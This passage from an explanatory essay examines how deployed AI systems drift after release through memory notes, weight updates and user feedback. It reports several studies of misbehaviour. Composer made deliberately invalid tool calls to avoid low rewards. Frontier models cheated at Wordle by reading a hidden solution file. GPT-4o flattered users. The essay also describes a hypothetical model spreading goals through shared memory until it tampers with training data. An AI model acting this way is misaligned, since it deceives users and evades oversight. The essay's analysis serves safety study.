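The agent, based on GPT-4.1 mini, had a description of itself that went into every context. Tallam replaced a description that emphasised care and uncertainty with one that emphasised speed and decisiveness. Simulated users then told the agent repeatedly that they valued quick answers, and it saved notes on this. Finally, Tallam restored the careful description but kept the notes. Another model rated the agent's advice on five risky business decisions from 1 to 7 for decisiveness. The average was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that remained was

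(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

Tallam describes this as a ratchet because an owner can quickly restore the visible description, but by then the change has spread to the memory. The experiment is tiny, with one model, five tasks and one author. It is also confounded, because one of the users' messages asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness for this team. An agent that later gave the team quick answers was arguably doing its job. To show that the temporary description had a lasting effect, the experiment would have needed a control agent that received the same requests but kept the careful description throughout.

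A later pilot in the same paper weakens the case that memory was responsible. Tallam collected 240 answers from two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, using 50 general technical questions and answers as the memory. This time Tallam measured how far the answers had moved from the original ones by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For GPT-4o mini, the distance was 0.153 with the new description alone, 0.196 with the new description and the memory, and 0.149 with the old description and the memory. The new description accounted for most of the movement. Memory added fairly little, which Tallam attributes partly to the bland material.

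The last of those figures is hard to interpret. The memory may have preserved the change, or adding any 50 items to a context may move the answers about that far. The pilot results can't distinguish between these explanations because there was no run with the old description and an empty memory. Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 answers that includes this run and one that adds meaningless filler of the same length.

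Tallam already expects the run with an empty memory to show almost no difference from the start. Restoring both the description and the memory makes the input byte-for-byte identical to the original, and a frozen network cannot store the change anywhere else.

### How a belief can change what a goal means

The experiments so far involve habits and preferences. Seth Herd argued in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) that memory could also change how a system applies its deepest goals, even if the goals themselves stay the same. A system acts on its goals through its beliefs about the world, so a new belief can change what the same goal requires.

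Suppose training has given a model the goal of being helpful, honest and harmless to people. During a task, the model concludes that "people" includes certain animals or AI systems, and it saves the conclusion. When it reads that note in later sessions, it will apply the same goal to those animals or AI systems as well. Herd compares this with a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killed animals, though the child may have cared about animals all along.

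If Herd is right, measuring a model's goals at release is like measuring the tastes of Lucas's sellers, and a tester would still need to know what the system will come to believe.

Herd grants that most of what a system learns will only help it pursue its goals more effectively. But those lessons can't be cleanly separated from the others, because both take the form of useful notes about the world. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term memory in the way he had in mind, and he said the idea could be tested with existing tools.

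The later experiments support part of his argument. Notes clearly change the behaviour of frozen models, sometimes in matters that the notes do not mention. But the changes look more like imitation or distraction than like a model adopting a new belief and reasoning through its consequences. A model that answers from an outdated fact when the current one is in its context may not reliably apply a new definition of "people" either. Models could become more reliable at this as they get better at using their notes. It is also not obvious that a model is safer when it applies a definition erratically than when it applies it consistently.

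### Notes that spread

In Herd's example, one conclusion affects the sessions that read it. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen considered how such a conclusion could multiply. Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they may be working against their developers.

Mallen imagines a model that in most sessions does nothing unusual about how its developer treats AI systems. Very occasionally, it writes a note in a shared memory to make later sessions more inclined to improve that treatment, and some sessions that read the note write similar ones. Over a long deployment, this rare disposition could become common, and might eventually be strong enough to motivate acts such as secretly tampering with future models' training data.

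Goals that involve long-term influence are more likely to spread through memory, because a session with such a goal has a reason to pass it on, while a session whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet does not. Tests could miss these goals because they rarely show before release. Testers could fill a memory with invented notes, but Mallen doubts that they could reproduce one that a very long chain of sessions had written, read and selected from.

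A calculation with invented numbers shows how little may separate a harmless note from one that spreads. Suppose 20 later sessions read each note before it drops out of use, and each reader has a probability p of writing a new copy. Each note then produces an average of 20p copies in the next generation.

- If p is 4 per cent, that is 0.8 copies. Starting from 100 notes, about one copy is left after 20 generations.
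- If p is 6 per cent, that is 1.2 copies. Starting from 100 notes, there are about 3,800 copies after 20 generations.

Even at 6 per cent, a single note has about a 67 per cent chance of dying out, usually early, because few of its first readers happen to copy it. With ten separate notes, the chance that at least one keeps spreading is about 98 per cent. A tester who ran the experiment once, with one note, could easily see it die out and conclude that notes of this kind don't spread.

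She could instead plant the note in many sessions and count the copies. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below the tipping point of 5 per cent, she would need about 1,000 readings if 4 per cent of them produced a copy. That is feasible, and because the weights are frozen, p stays the same for a given note and kind of task. But she has to know which note to plant, and the tipping point depends on how many sessions read each note. If the company later connects more agents to the memory, so that 30 sessions read each note instead of 20, a p of 4 per cent gives an average of 1.2 copies per note, which is enough for the note to spread.

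In a real memory, unlike in this model, notes compete for space, software merges duplicates, some tasks lead to more copying than others, and a person may notice and delete a strange note. Most of these differences would slow the spread, though merging several copies into one prominent note could speed it up.

In May 2025, Mallen called the risk speculative and said that there were no clear concrete examples. Herd had mentioned reports of sessions in which ChatGPT claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, possibly helped by the memory feature, but he had not checked them. The refund experiment that Shao and colleagues published later in 2025 shows something closer to Mallen's mechanism, since one incident stored in memory changed how the agent treated later customers. The simulation had a single agent, which kept a habit that customers rewarded. It did not pass a goal to another agent,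 and nothing in the experiment suggests that it was trying to influence its successors.

### Reading and erasing the notes

Defenders of the comparison with physics can reply that memory is the easiest part of the system to inspect, since the notes are usually plain text. ChatGPT users can read a summary of their notes, and Claude's dreaming leaves the old memory store in place. A tester can copy the model snapshot and the notes, delete one line and rerun the same request to see how that line affected the output.

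The reply is right about what an owner can do, but a harmful note can be hard to recognize by reading it. In the experiments, harmless-looking notes, such as one saying that the user skims novels or a list of good ways to fix bugs, led to skipped checks and harmful code. A reader would have to guess which future request each note might affect. Mallen adds that future systems may store vectors, which people could not read, instead of text.

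Erasing the memory works better. Clearing m while keeping the same θ and instructions restores the system that the developer tested, apart from the server and software faults that affect any model. As a last resort, this is a much more complete remedy than any government has for a change in expectations. It also discards everything the system has learned in use. In Tablan and colleagues' banking test, Sonnet 5 performed best on its fourth attempt, completing 48 of 97 tasks, and clearing its memory would return it to about 24. An owner who depends on the improvement will be reluctant to clear the memory over a suspicion.

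## What happens when the weights keep changing after release?

Clearing an agent's memory restores the system its developer tested only if the weights have stayed the same. Developers often replace a released model's weights θ with new weights θ′, and some can do it every few hours. This contradicts Premise 1, that nobody changes a released model's weights while people are using it.

Companies usually change a model's weights by releasing a new snapshot. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September, while OpenAI's interval lengthened from 46 days to 51. Many of these releases were cheaper versions of existing models. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Anthropic added Claude Fable 5.2 and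 Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Testers who see a new name at least know that their old results may not apply, but a company can also change the weights without changing the name. GPT-4o had five major updates in ChatGPT in about a year.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has cut the time between weight updates to hours by training on its users' responses. Some researchers go further and change the weights while the model is working on a user's request. As of late November 2026, no company had disclosed doing this outside research.

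### Why new training erases old learning

Developers freeze weights partly because of catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new destroys what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that it is just as inevitable in large language models.

A network with two weights shows how training after release can break something a network has already learned. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1, so it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it on one new example, where the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training changes each weight in proportion to its input, so w₁ rises to 3 and w₂, whose input is zero, stays at 1. The network now gets the new example right, but it gives 4 instead of 2 for the old input.

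Weights of 3 and −1 would get both examples right, and training on the two together would have found those weights. Developers do the same on a large scale when they mix old training data with new, but this is slow and expensive for a model trained on much of the internet.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes less computation. It freezes each large matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the network computes with W + AB. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million numbers, while A and B hold 64,000 in total if their width is 8. The developer can remove A and B to get the original model back. Transformer's article compares LoRA to sticking notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

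There are other reasons to keep weights fixed. If a model learned from every conversation, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist, and enough ordinary users would probably make it forget its original training. Separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because a server could no longer batch different users' requests.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic, even though the company had tested it before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account.

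To update a model, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them using several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

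A modest increase in how much user ratings count during training can push a model toward flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 0.4 as much as the main signal, the candid answer scores higher overall, 1.00 to 0.96. If they count for 0.6 as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10.

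OpenAI's standard tests of the GPT‑4o update generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The rollout to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users, began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous snapshot, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

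Outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, because the company released several changes together and the diagnosis is its own. But the mechanism is plausible and resembles how the simulated agent learned from customers' ratings to hand out refunds. That agent stored what it had learned in its own notes, whereas a change to GPT-4o's weights reached everyone who used it.

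The company has since promised to let personality and honesty problems block a launch even when the measurements look good. That would help with the next such failure only if someone notices it.

### Training on live users

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) describes how the company trains the model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, on the suggestions users accept and reject.

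In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and staying silent earns nothing. If a suggestion has a probability p of being accepted, showing it earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model's average reward is positive when it shows a suggestion that users accept 40 per cent of the time, and negative when it shows one that they accept 10 per cent of the time. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and penalised behaviour less likely.

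The policy gradient theorem, on which this method is based, requires suggestions from the model that the engineers are currently training. Data collected before a weight update comes from a different model, so they have to release each new version to users before they can take the next training step. Jain says releasing a version and collecting its data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The finished model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

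In March 2026 Cursor extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has got significantly worse. In a comparison on real users, the code that Composer wrote survived in the user's project 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains, reported by the company itself, are modest, but the cycle can repeat several times a day.

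Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make them deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor's engineers noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

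Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work on real users than in simulations, and that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows why that condition matters, because its users appeared to want the flattery. Programmers may be better judges of code suggestions, since they soon find out whether the code works, but someone who asks for marriage advice might never learn that the answer was bad.

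### Learning while in use

In test-time training, the software updates a model's weights on the input the model is processing, such as a long document.

1. The model reads a chunk of the text and predicts each token.
2. The software computes the loss, L, which is large when the model gave the actual tokens low probabilities.
3. It changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss: θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L shows which direction increases the loss fastest and η sets the size of the step.
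4. The model reads the next chunk with θ′.

At the end of the document, the software can keep or discard the updated weights, θ′. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, limits the changes to a small memory module beside the main network. The module updates itself when the text is surprising. The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million weights, very few by commercial standards.

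*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises this idea. It points out that a standard transformer has parts that change at two extreme speeds. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing afterwards, while the feed-forward weights hold what the model learned in training and never change in use. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

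The Hope design adds intermediate update speeds. It replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of them, each updating its weights after a fixed number of tokens. One might update every 100 tokens and another every 10,000. The fast networks pick up new material quickly but soon lose it, while the slow ones change little and keep what they learn for longer. If a fast network forgets something, it can partly recover it from a slower one.

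Behrouz and colleagues added chains of components that update at different speeds to a Llama 3 model and trained it further. They then gave it material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little written text, one after the other. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in the first language after it was given the second. The model with three update speeds did nearly as well as when it had studied only one language. This suggests that forgetting depends partly on the network's design, though the experiment used a research model and only two languages.

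In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method called SEAL to teach a model to write its own training material.

1. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of statements that follow from the passage.
2. The software trains the model briefly on the self-edit, which turns θ into θ′.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
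4. If the answers have improved, the software trains the model to write more self-edits like that one.

SEAL raised the share of questions the model answered correctly without the passage from 33.5 to 47.0 per cent. The model's self-edits worked better than material written by GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit specified how to vary the examples and how strongly to train on them. A small Llama model solved the puzzle after 72.5 per cent of its self-edits (29 of 40), compared with 20 per cent (8 of 40) before it had practised writing them and none without a change of weights. However, the researchers tested only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and chose them because the model could solve them with the right settings.

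SEAL has not solved catastrophic forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) points out that SEAL accepts edits without checking what they damage, so later edits can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. *STABLE* adds a gate that tests each proposed edit and rejects it or scales it down if it causes too much forgetting.

In November 2026 Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors posted a preprint in which a model edits its own weights directly, without training. According to the Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights received those weights, a set of graded mathematics answers and a programming workspace, and could run itself up to 20 times to test a change. Its best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 problems it had not seen. Another edit gained 4.0 points. In the other eight sessions under the same rules, it withdrew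 its edit, submitted nothing or made a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Three smaller versions of the model made no edit or damaged themselves.

In the preprint *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build on each other, and The Rio Times found no independent replication. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, wrote that people might one day cite the preprint as a major turning point, which seems premature. The preprint recommends that a person approve every model such a system produces.

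### Does the model remember what it learned?

Researchers often judge test-time training by whether an update lowers the model's perplexity, a standard measure of how badly it predicts text, on the text that comes next. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that this is weak evidence of memory. An assistant told once that a user is allergic to nuts should still act on it next week, when the conversation is no longer in its input.

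Researchers gave three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, a sentence containing an invented access code and made one small LoRA update to each model on it. Then they removed the sentence and asked for the code. The update worked by the usual measures, because all three models gave the right code a higher probability than before. But they produced the right code in none of the 48 tests, whether the question was direct, reworded or delayed. An update can raise the right answer's probability from 1 to 2 per cent, for example, and the model will still favour a wrong answer at 60 per cent.

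A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 72.9 per cent on direct questions and 54.2 per cent on reworded ones. It also wrecked almost everything else the researchers checked. Locality, the share of unrelated tests on which the model still behaved properly, fell from 97.9 to 9.7 per cent. This is catastrophic forgetting again, caused by a single fact. Meanwhile a simple text search, which found the sentence and put it back in the context, led to the right answer in 48 cases out of 48. (Search failed when the researchers added misleading decoy sentences, so it isn't a complete solution either.)

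Song and colleagues also examined 24 papers on test-time training and related methods, and found that most did not test whether a model could later use a fact in a new conversation. They place SEAL in the middle of their scale because it stores information in the weights but has not had to learn from a single casual remark by a user. Their own experiment used about the simplest update possible, and they accept that better methods may pass the test.

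Weights may be better suited to storing goals than facts. Han (2026), in *Memory Depth, Not Memory Access*, gave small models a stream of 200 events about a simulated user with a lasting goal, mixed with distractions and temporary requests for the opposite. One system stored every event and searched for relevant ones. Another updated a LoRA adapter only for events that were both surprising and related to the user's goal, two or three times per stream. With GPT-2, the search system scored higher on recent facts (0.956 versus 0.463), but the adapter system scored higher on still following the goal (0.904 versus 0.398).

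The advantage disappeared with a larger model, Mistral-7B, at the same settings. Updating on every event gave a goal score of 0.333 and updating selectively gave 0.362, both below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gentler updates raised the selective score to 0.919, but a check for interference from another user's events then gave the worst possible result. The experiment is artificial and its models are small, but it suggests that developers would have to retune the update strength for each new model.

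### Safety after self-training

A model that trains itself can also become less cautious. Shao and colleagues, whose programming agent refused fewer harmful requests once it had notes, also studied models that update their weights on tasks they generate or choose themselves.

| Self-training method | Starting model | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero: the model sets itself programming problems and solves them | Qwen2.5 with 7 or 14 billion weights, in general and coding versions | HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and HEx-PHI (harmful requests); RedCode-Gen (harmful code) for the coding versions |
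| AgentGen: the model trains on planning tasks in environments it has generated | Llama 3.1 70B | Agent-SafetyBench (risky behaviour by agents) |
| SEAgent: the agent practises the steps at which it recently failed | UI-TARS 7B, which operates a computer | RiOSWorld (risks in computer use) |

Every model that used the first two methods became less safe. SEAgent got worse in most of the risk categories. After self-training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

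To track the decline in safety, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps on the two smaller Qwen models and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. Safety fell gradually throughout. This could happen even if none of the training problems were harmful. Catastrophic forgetting is a natural explanation, since the models did not practice refusing requests. However, the experiment compared each model only with its earlier self. A copy trained for equally long on ordinary programming exercises might have declined as much, in which case the danger would come from narrow training in general rather than self-training in particular.

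Some of the starting models were also base models, which have had no separate training in refusing requests, so the results are weaker evidence about a heavily safety-trained commercial model. Because the decline was gradual, a tester who checked these models every ten steps would have had plenty of warning, whereas the refund agent gave no sign of its collapse.

### How near is continual learning?

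Podcasters and AI executives disagreed publicly in 2025 about how hard it would be to achieve continual learning, the ability to add new knowledge and skills without losing old ones. In June the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. In August Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had some evidence that the problem was less difficult than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

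Others questioned whether anyone needs to solve continual learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected bigger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. Transformer's article, which reports all these views, also describes workarounds that make them plausible, such as context windows of a million tokens or more and searchable stores of notes.

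With about five weeks of 2026 left, whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as "satisfying". If saved notes count, Anthropic and OpenAI both sell systems that learn between sessions, and the banking agents with a memory improved with practice. If the weights have to change, Cursor is the clearest commercial example, but its models learn fairly narrow tasks from the combined reactions of many users. No public result shows a large general model learning a new job over months, as an employee does, by updating its weights while keeping its other abilities. The experiments on access codes and self-written edits fall far short of that. The public evidence therefore favors Patel and Sutskever, but companies don't publish everything they try, and Amodei's unpublished evidence is impossible to judge.

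### Safety methods that assume frozen weights

Many checks on a frozen model stop working, or need repeating, once its weights change. *Reluplex* proofs, OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations, and estimates of how readily a model copies a dangerous note all apply to one snapshot, so a developer has to redo them after each update.

Methods that work inside the network can fail less visibly. The rule that keeps a chatbot near its usual character measures each answer along a fixed direction, v, and corrects any that fall below a floor. Suppose the floor is 5 and an update rotates the true direction by 60 degrees. A healthy answer that measures 6 along the new direction measures only 6 × cos 60° = 3 along the old one, so the software adds 2v to an answer that needed no correction. Engineers would have to find the direction again after each substantial update.

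Controls outside the network, such as an output filter, a limit on which files an agent can open or a person who approves payments, don't depend on the weights in this way. They keep working as the weights change, though a model whose training rewards getting past them may become better at doing so.

### A series of snapshots

Someone who thinks a trained model is like a physical system can reply that an updated model is a series of frozen ones, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Users get one of them at a time, and the developer can test it like any other snapshot. Ordinary software companies work this way. GitHub, whose completion tool competes with Cursor's, trains dozens of candidate models a month and evaluates each new one through offline tests, use by its own staff and experiments on customers.

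The reply is correct as long as the tests take less time than the interval between updates and measure the right things. GPT-4o passed its tests, and OpenAI needed about two days of watching real use to recognise the problem. On a five-hour cycle, a company could release nine more versions in those two days, each trained on the reactions of people using a faulty version. Some failures take even longer to appear, such as people becoming dependent on a chatbot over months.

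Frequent updates can also hide a gradual decline. Suppose a model fails on 1 per cent of safety prompts, and each update increases that rate by a fiftieth of its current value. The developer runs 10,000 prompts on every version and compares the result with the previous version's. The first update raises the expected number of failures from 100 to 102, which is too small a change to detect because chance alone moves the count by about 10. The increase from each later update is also too small to detect. But after a week of updates every five hours, or about 34 updates, the expected number is 196. Comparing that version with the original would show the change clearly.

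When a model keeps learning after release, its developer should test each version against a fixed baseline and keep every snapshot. If 34 saved versions separate a good model from a bad one, the developer can find the update that caused the problem in about six rounds by testing the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. This works only if a single update is responsible. If the model declined gradually, the developer has to choose how far to go back and how much useful learning to lose.

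This defence is harder to apply to updates during use because the number of snapshots depends on the number of users. If only one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had been given personal weights, there would have been 500,000 versions. Running 3,000 prompts on each would take 1.5 billion tests, and the results would only hold until the next update. A gate like the one in *STABLE* can run a few quick checks before accepting an edit, but not a two-day trial.

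A developer whose model keeps changing after release would do better to test the update procedure, by starting from one snapshot, training it on many different streams of user data and measuring where the weights end up. Shao and colleagues' 200-step runs are a small example. The developer can repeat the experiment as often as she likes, but she has to supply the users. In a system like Cursor's, users' reactions depend on the model they have just been using, so whether repeated retraining stabilizes depends on the users as well as the procedure.

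## How does the world's reaction to a model change its behaviour?

Even if nobody retrains a model on people's reactions, those reactions can change what it does, because they change the inputs it receives.

Imagine an airline whose chatbot has frozen weights and no memory. It waives the fee for changing a flight for 80 per cent of customers who mention an illness and for 10 per cent of those who don't. At first only 5 per cent of customers mention one, so the share of fees it waives is

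0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 10 = 13.5 per cent

Then somebody posts on a travel forum that mentioning an illness helps get a fee waived. A few months later, 60 per cent of customers mention one and the chatbot waives 52 per cent of fees, although it responds to each kind of message exactly as it did before release.

Let w be the state of the world outside the system, including what customers know and what websites say. One round of the loop is

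c = g(w)

y ~ f(θ, c)

w′ = h(w, y)

Here g is the process that turns the state of the world into the model's input, and h is how the world responds to the output. These equations resemble the ones for persistent memory, with w in place of m. An owner can read m and restore an old copy of it, but the airline can do neither with w. Even if it reinstalled the original snapshot and instructions, customers would still remember the advice about illness.

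A tester's findings also become part of w. If she publishes a report on what makes the chatbot generous, the report may cause the same change as the forum post. Premise 3, that the function does not react to being studied, would still be true of the network, but the people who use it would have reacted.

### Better scores for worse essays

The world that reacts to a model can be just one other program. In self-refinement, one copy of a model writes something, a second copy grades it and comments, and the first copy revises. Developers use this to improve answers without training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can produce reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task any better.

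The experiment started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. GPT-3.5 played both author and judge, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and the author rewrote it. People with a humanities background scored the same essays against the same criteria, with three people per essay and nobody seeing two versions of the same one.

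The judge and the people gave the original essays similar marks. After that, the judge's marks rose far above the people's, and in the last round the people's marks fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar and punctuation were the only areas where both sets of marks kept improving.

The inflated marks came from the history that author and judge shared, rather than from GPT-3.5 being generous to its own text. When another copy of the judge marked each version without seeing the earlier rounds, its marks stayed close to the human markers'. The gap between the judge's marks and the human markers' was no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, and it widened when both saw three earlier rounds instead of one. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of one model misread the marking criteria in the same way, so the author drifts toward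 flaws the judge misses.

GPT-4 inflated its marks less, and people's opinion of its essays was rising by the end. The study is small and both models are old, so the effect may be a different size in current models. Pan and colleagues also describe related work in which a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic.

Later studies found similar behaviour in other settings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a commercial system in which an automated process revised the model's instructions to get better scores from a judge. One revision adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, which raised the pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

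Selection alone can have the same effect. Many systems draw several answers from a frozen model and return the one that a scoring program rates highest. If 1 per cent of the answers exploit a flaw in the scoring program, and the program always rates those highest, a system that picks the best of 50 will return one about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^50). An imperfect score isn't always harmful, though. Wahi points out that a judge that marks every answer two points too high still ranks the answers correctly.

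In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after a model has cheated once. The models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with the record of earlier games still in the context. The researchers hid the solution in a file and counted reading it as cheating. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often played several games before cheating, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 never cheated in this set-up.

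Roth and colleagues call the behaviour "addictive". A more mundane explanation is that the transcript now records where to find the answer, so cheating takes less effort the second time. Either way, a test that stops after one game would understate how often these three models cheat over ten games.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When a developer also retrains the model on the world's reactions, the weights change in every round, and the loop may settle or diverge. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which it settles. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that predicts a customer will probably default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

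Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with D(θ), the distribution of people and outcomes that results from using a model with weights θ. They define two kinds of good model.

- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the average loss of model θ on data from D(θ).
- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself, so retraining returns the same weights.

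A one-number model shows how retraining can lead to a stable point. Let θ be a published prediction, and suppose that the average outcome after people have reacted to it is 10 + εθ. (In Lucas's equation ε was a random shock, but here it measures how strongly people react.) If the loss is the squared error, the best prediction for any set of data is the average, so each retraining gives

θ′ = 10 + εθ

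| Retrainings | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 22 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 18.75 | 53.68 |

If each retraining changes the prediction from θ to 10 + εθ, then with ε = 0.5 the prediction approaches 20, and its distance from 20 halves each time. With ε = 1.2 the equation θ = 10 + 1.2θ still has a solution, −50, but each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from −50 by 1.2.

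The general theorem has three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the weights. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature the loss has anywhere. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions does not hold. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half, and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

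*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data gathered under earlier versions of the model. For example, when people react against the prediction so that θ′ = 10 − 1.2θ, ordinary retraining swings more and more widely (10, −2, 12.4, −4.9). If each retraining uses equal parts of the data from the last two versions, the swings die out and the prediction settles near 4.5. This method doesn't prevent divergence in the runaway case with ε = +1.2.

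A stable model may still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. If users reward flattery, as GPT-4o's users did, retraining could settle on a model that flatters them and keeps earning their approval.

The optimal model has a problem of its own, as a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. The coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads before anyone predicts anything, and a confident prediction of heads makes heads a little more likely. With μ = ε = 0.2 in their notation, the stable model predicts a 75 per cent chance of heads, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, but the true figure becomes only 77. Its average squared error is still lower, because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A developer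 who minimises error after people have reacted therefore rewards the model for steering them.

The theorem's guarantee does not cover products such as Cursor's, because the loss of a large neural network does not have the required curvature. The theory also treats D as fixed, so releasing the same model twice must produce the same data. But programmers who have spent a year with an assistant probably respond to it differently from those who are new to it.

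### Can a public forecast be correct?

A stable prediction comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Economists had asked long before whether such a prediction could exist, since people who read a forecast may act on it and make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that it could. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sets out their argument. Let P be the price that a forecaster announces for some commodity, and p the price that results once suppliers have responded. Then

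p = R(P)

and a correct public forecast is a number P* for which R(P*) = P*.

If the actual price R is a continuous and bounded function of the announced forecast P, some forecast will match the price it produces. For example, if prices always lie between 0 and 100, the actual price can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 100. As the forecast rises from 0 to 100, the actual price minus the forecast therefore changes continuously from at least zero to at most zero, so it must equal zero at some point. If farmers plant more when they expect high prices, R might be 100 − 0.5P. A forecast of 80 then produces a price of 60, but a forecast of about 66.7 produces a price of about 66.7.

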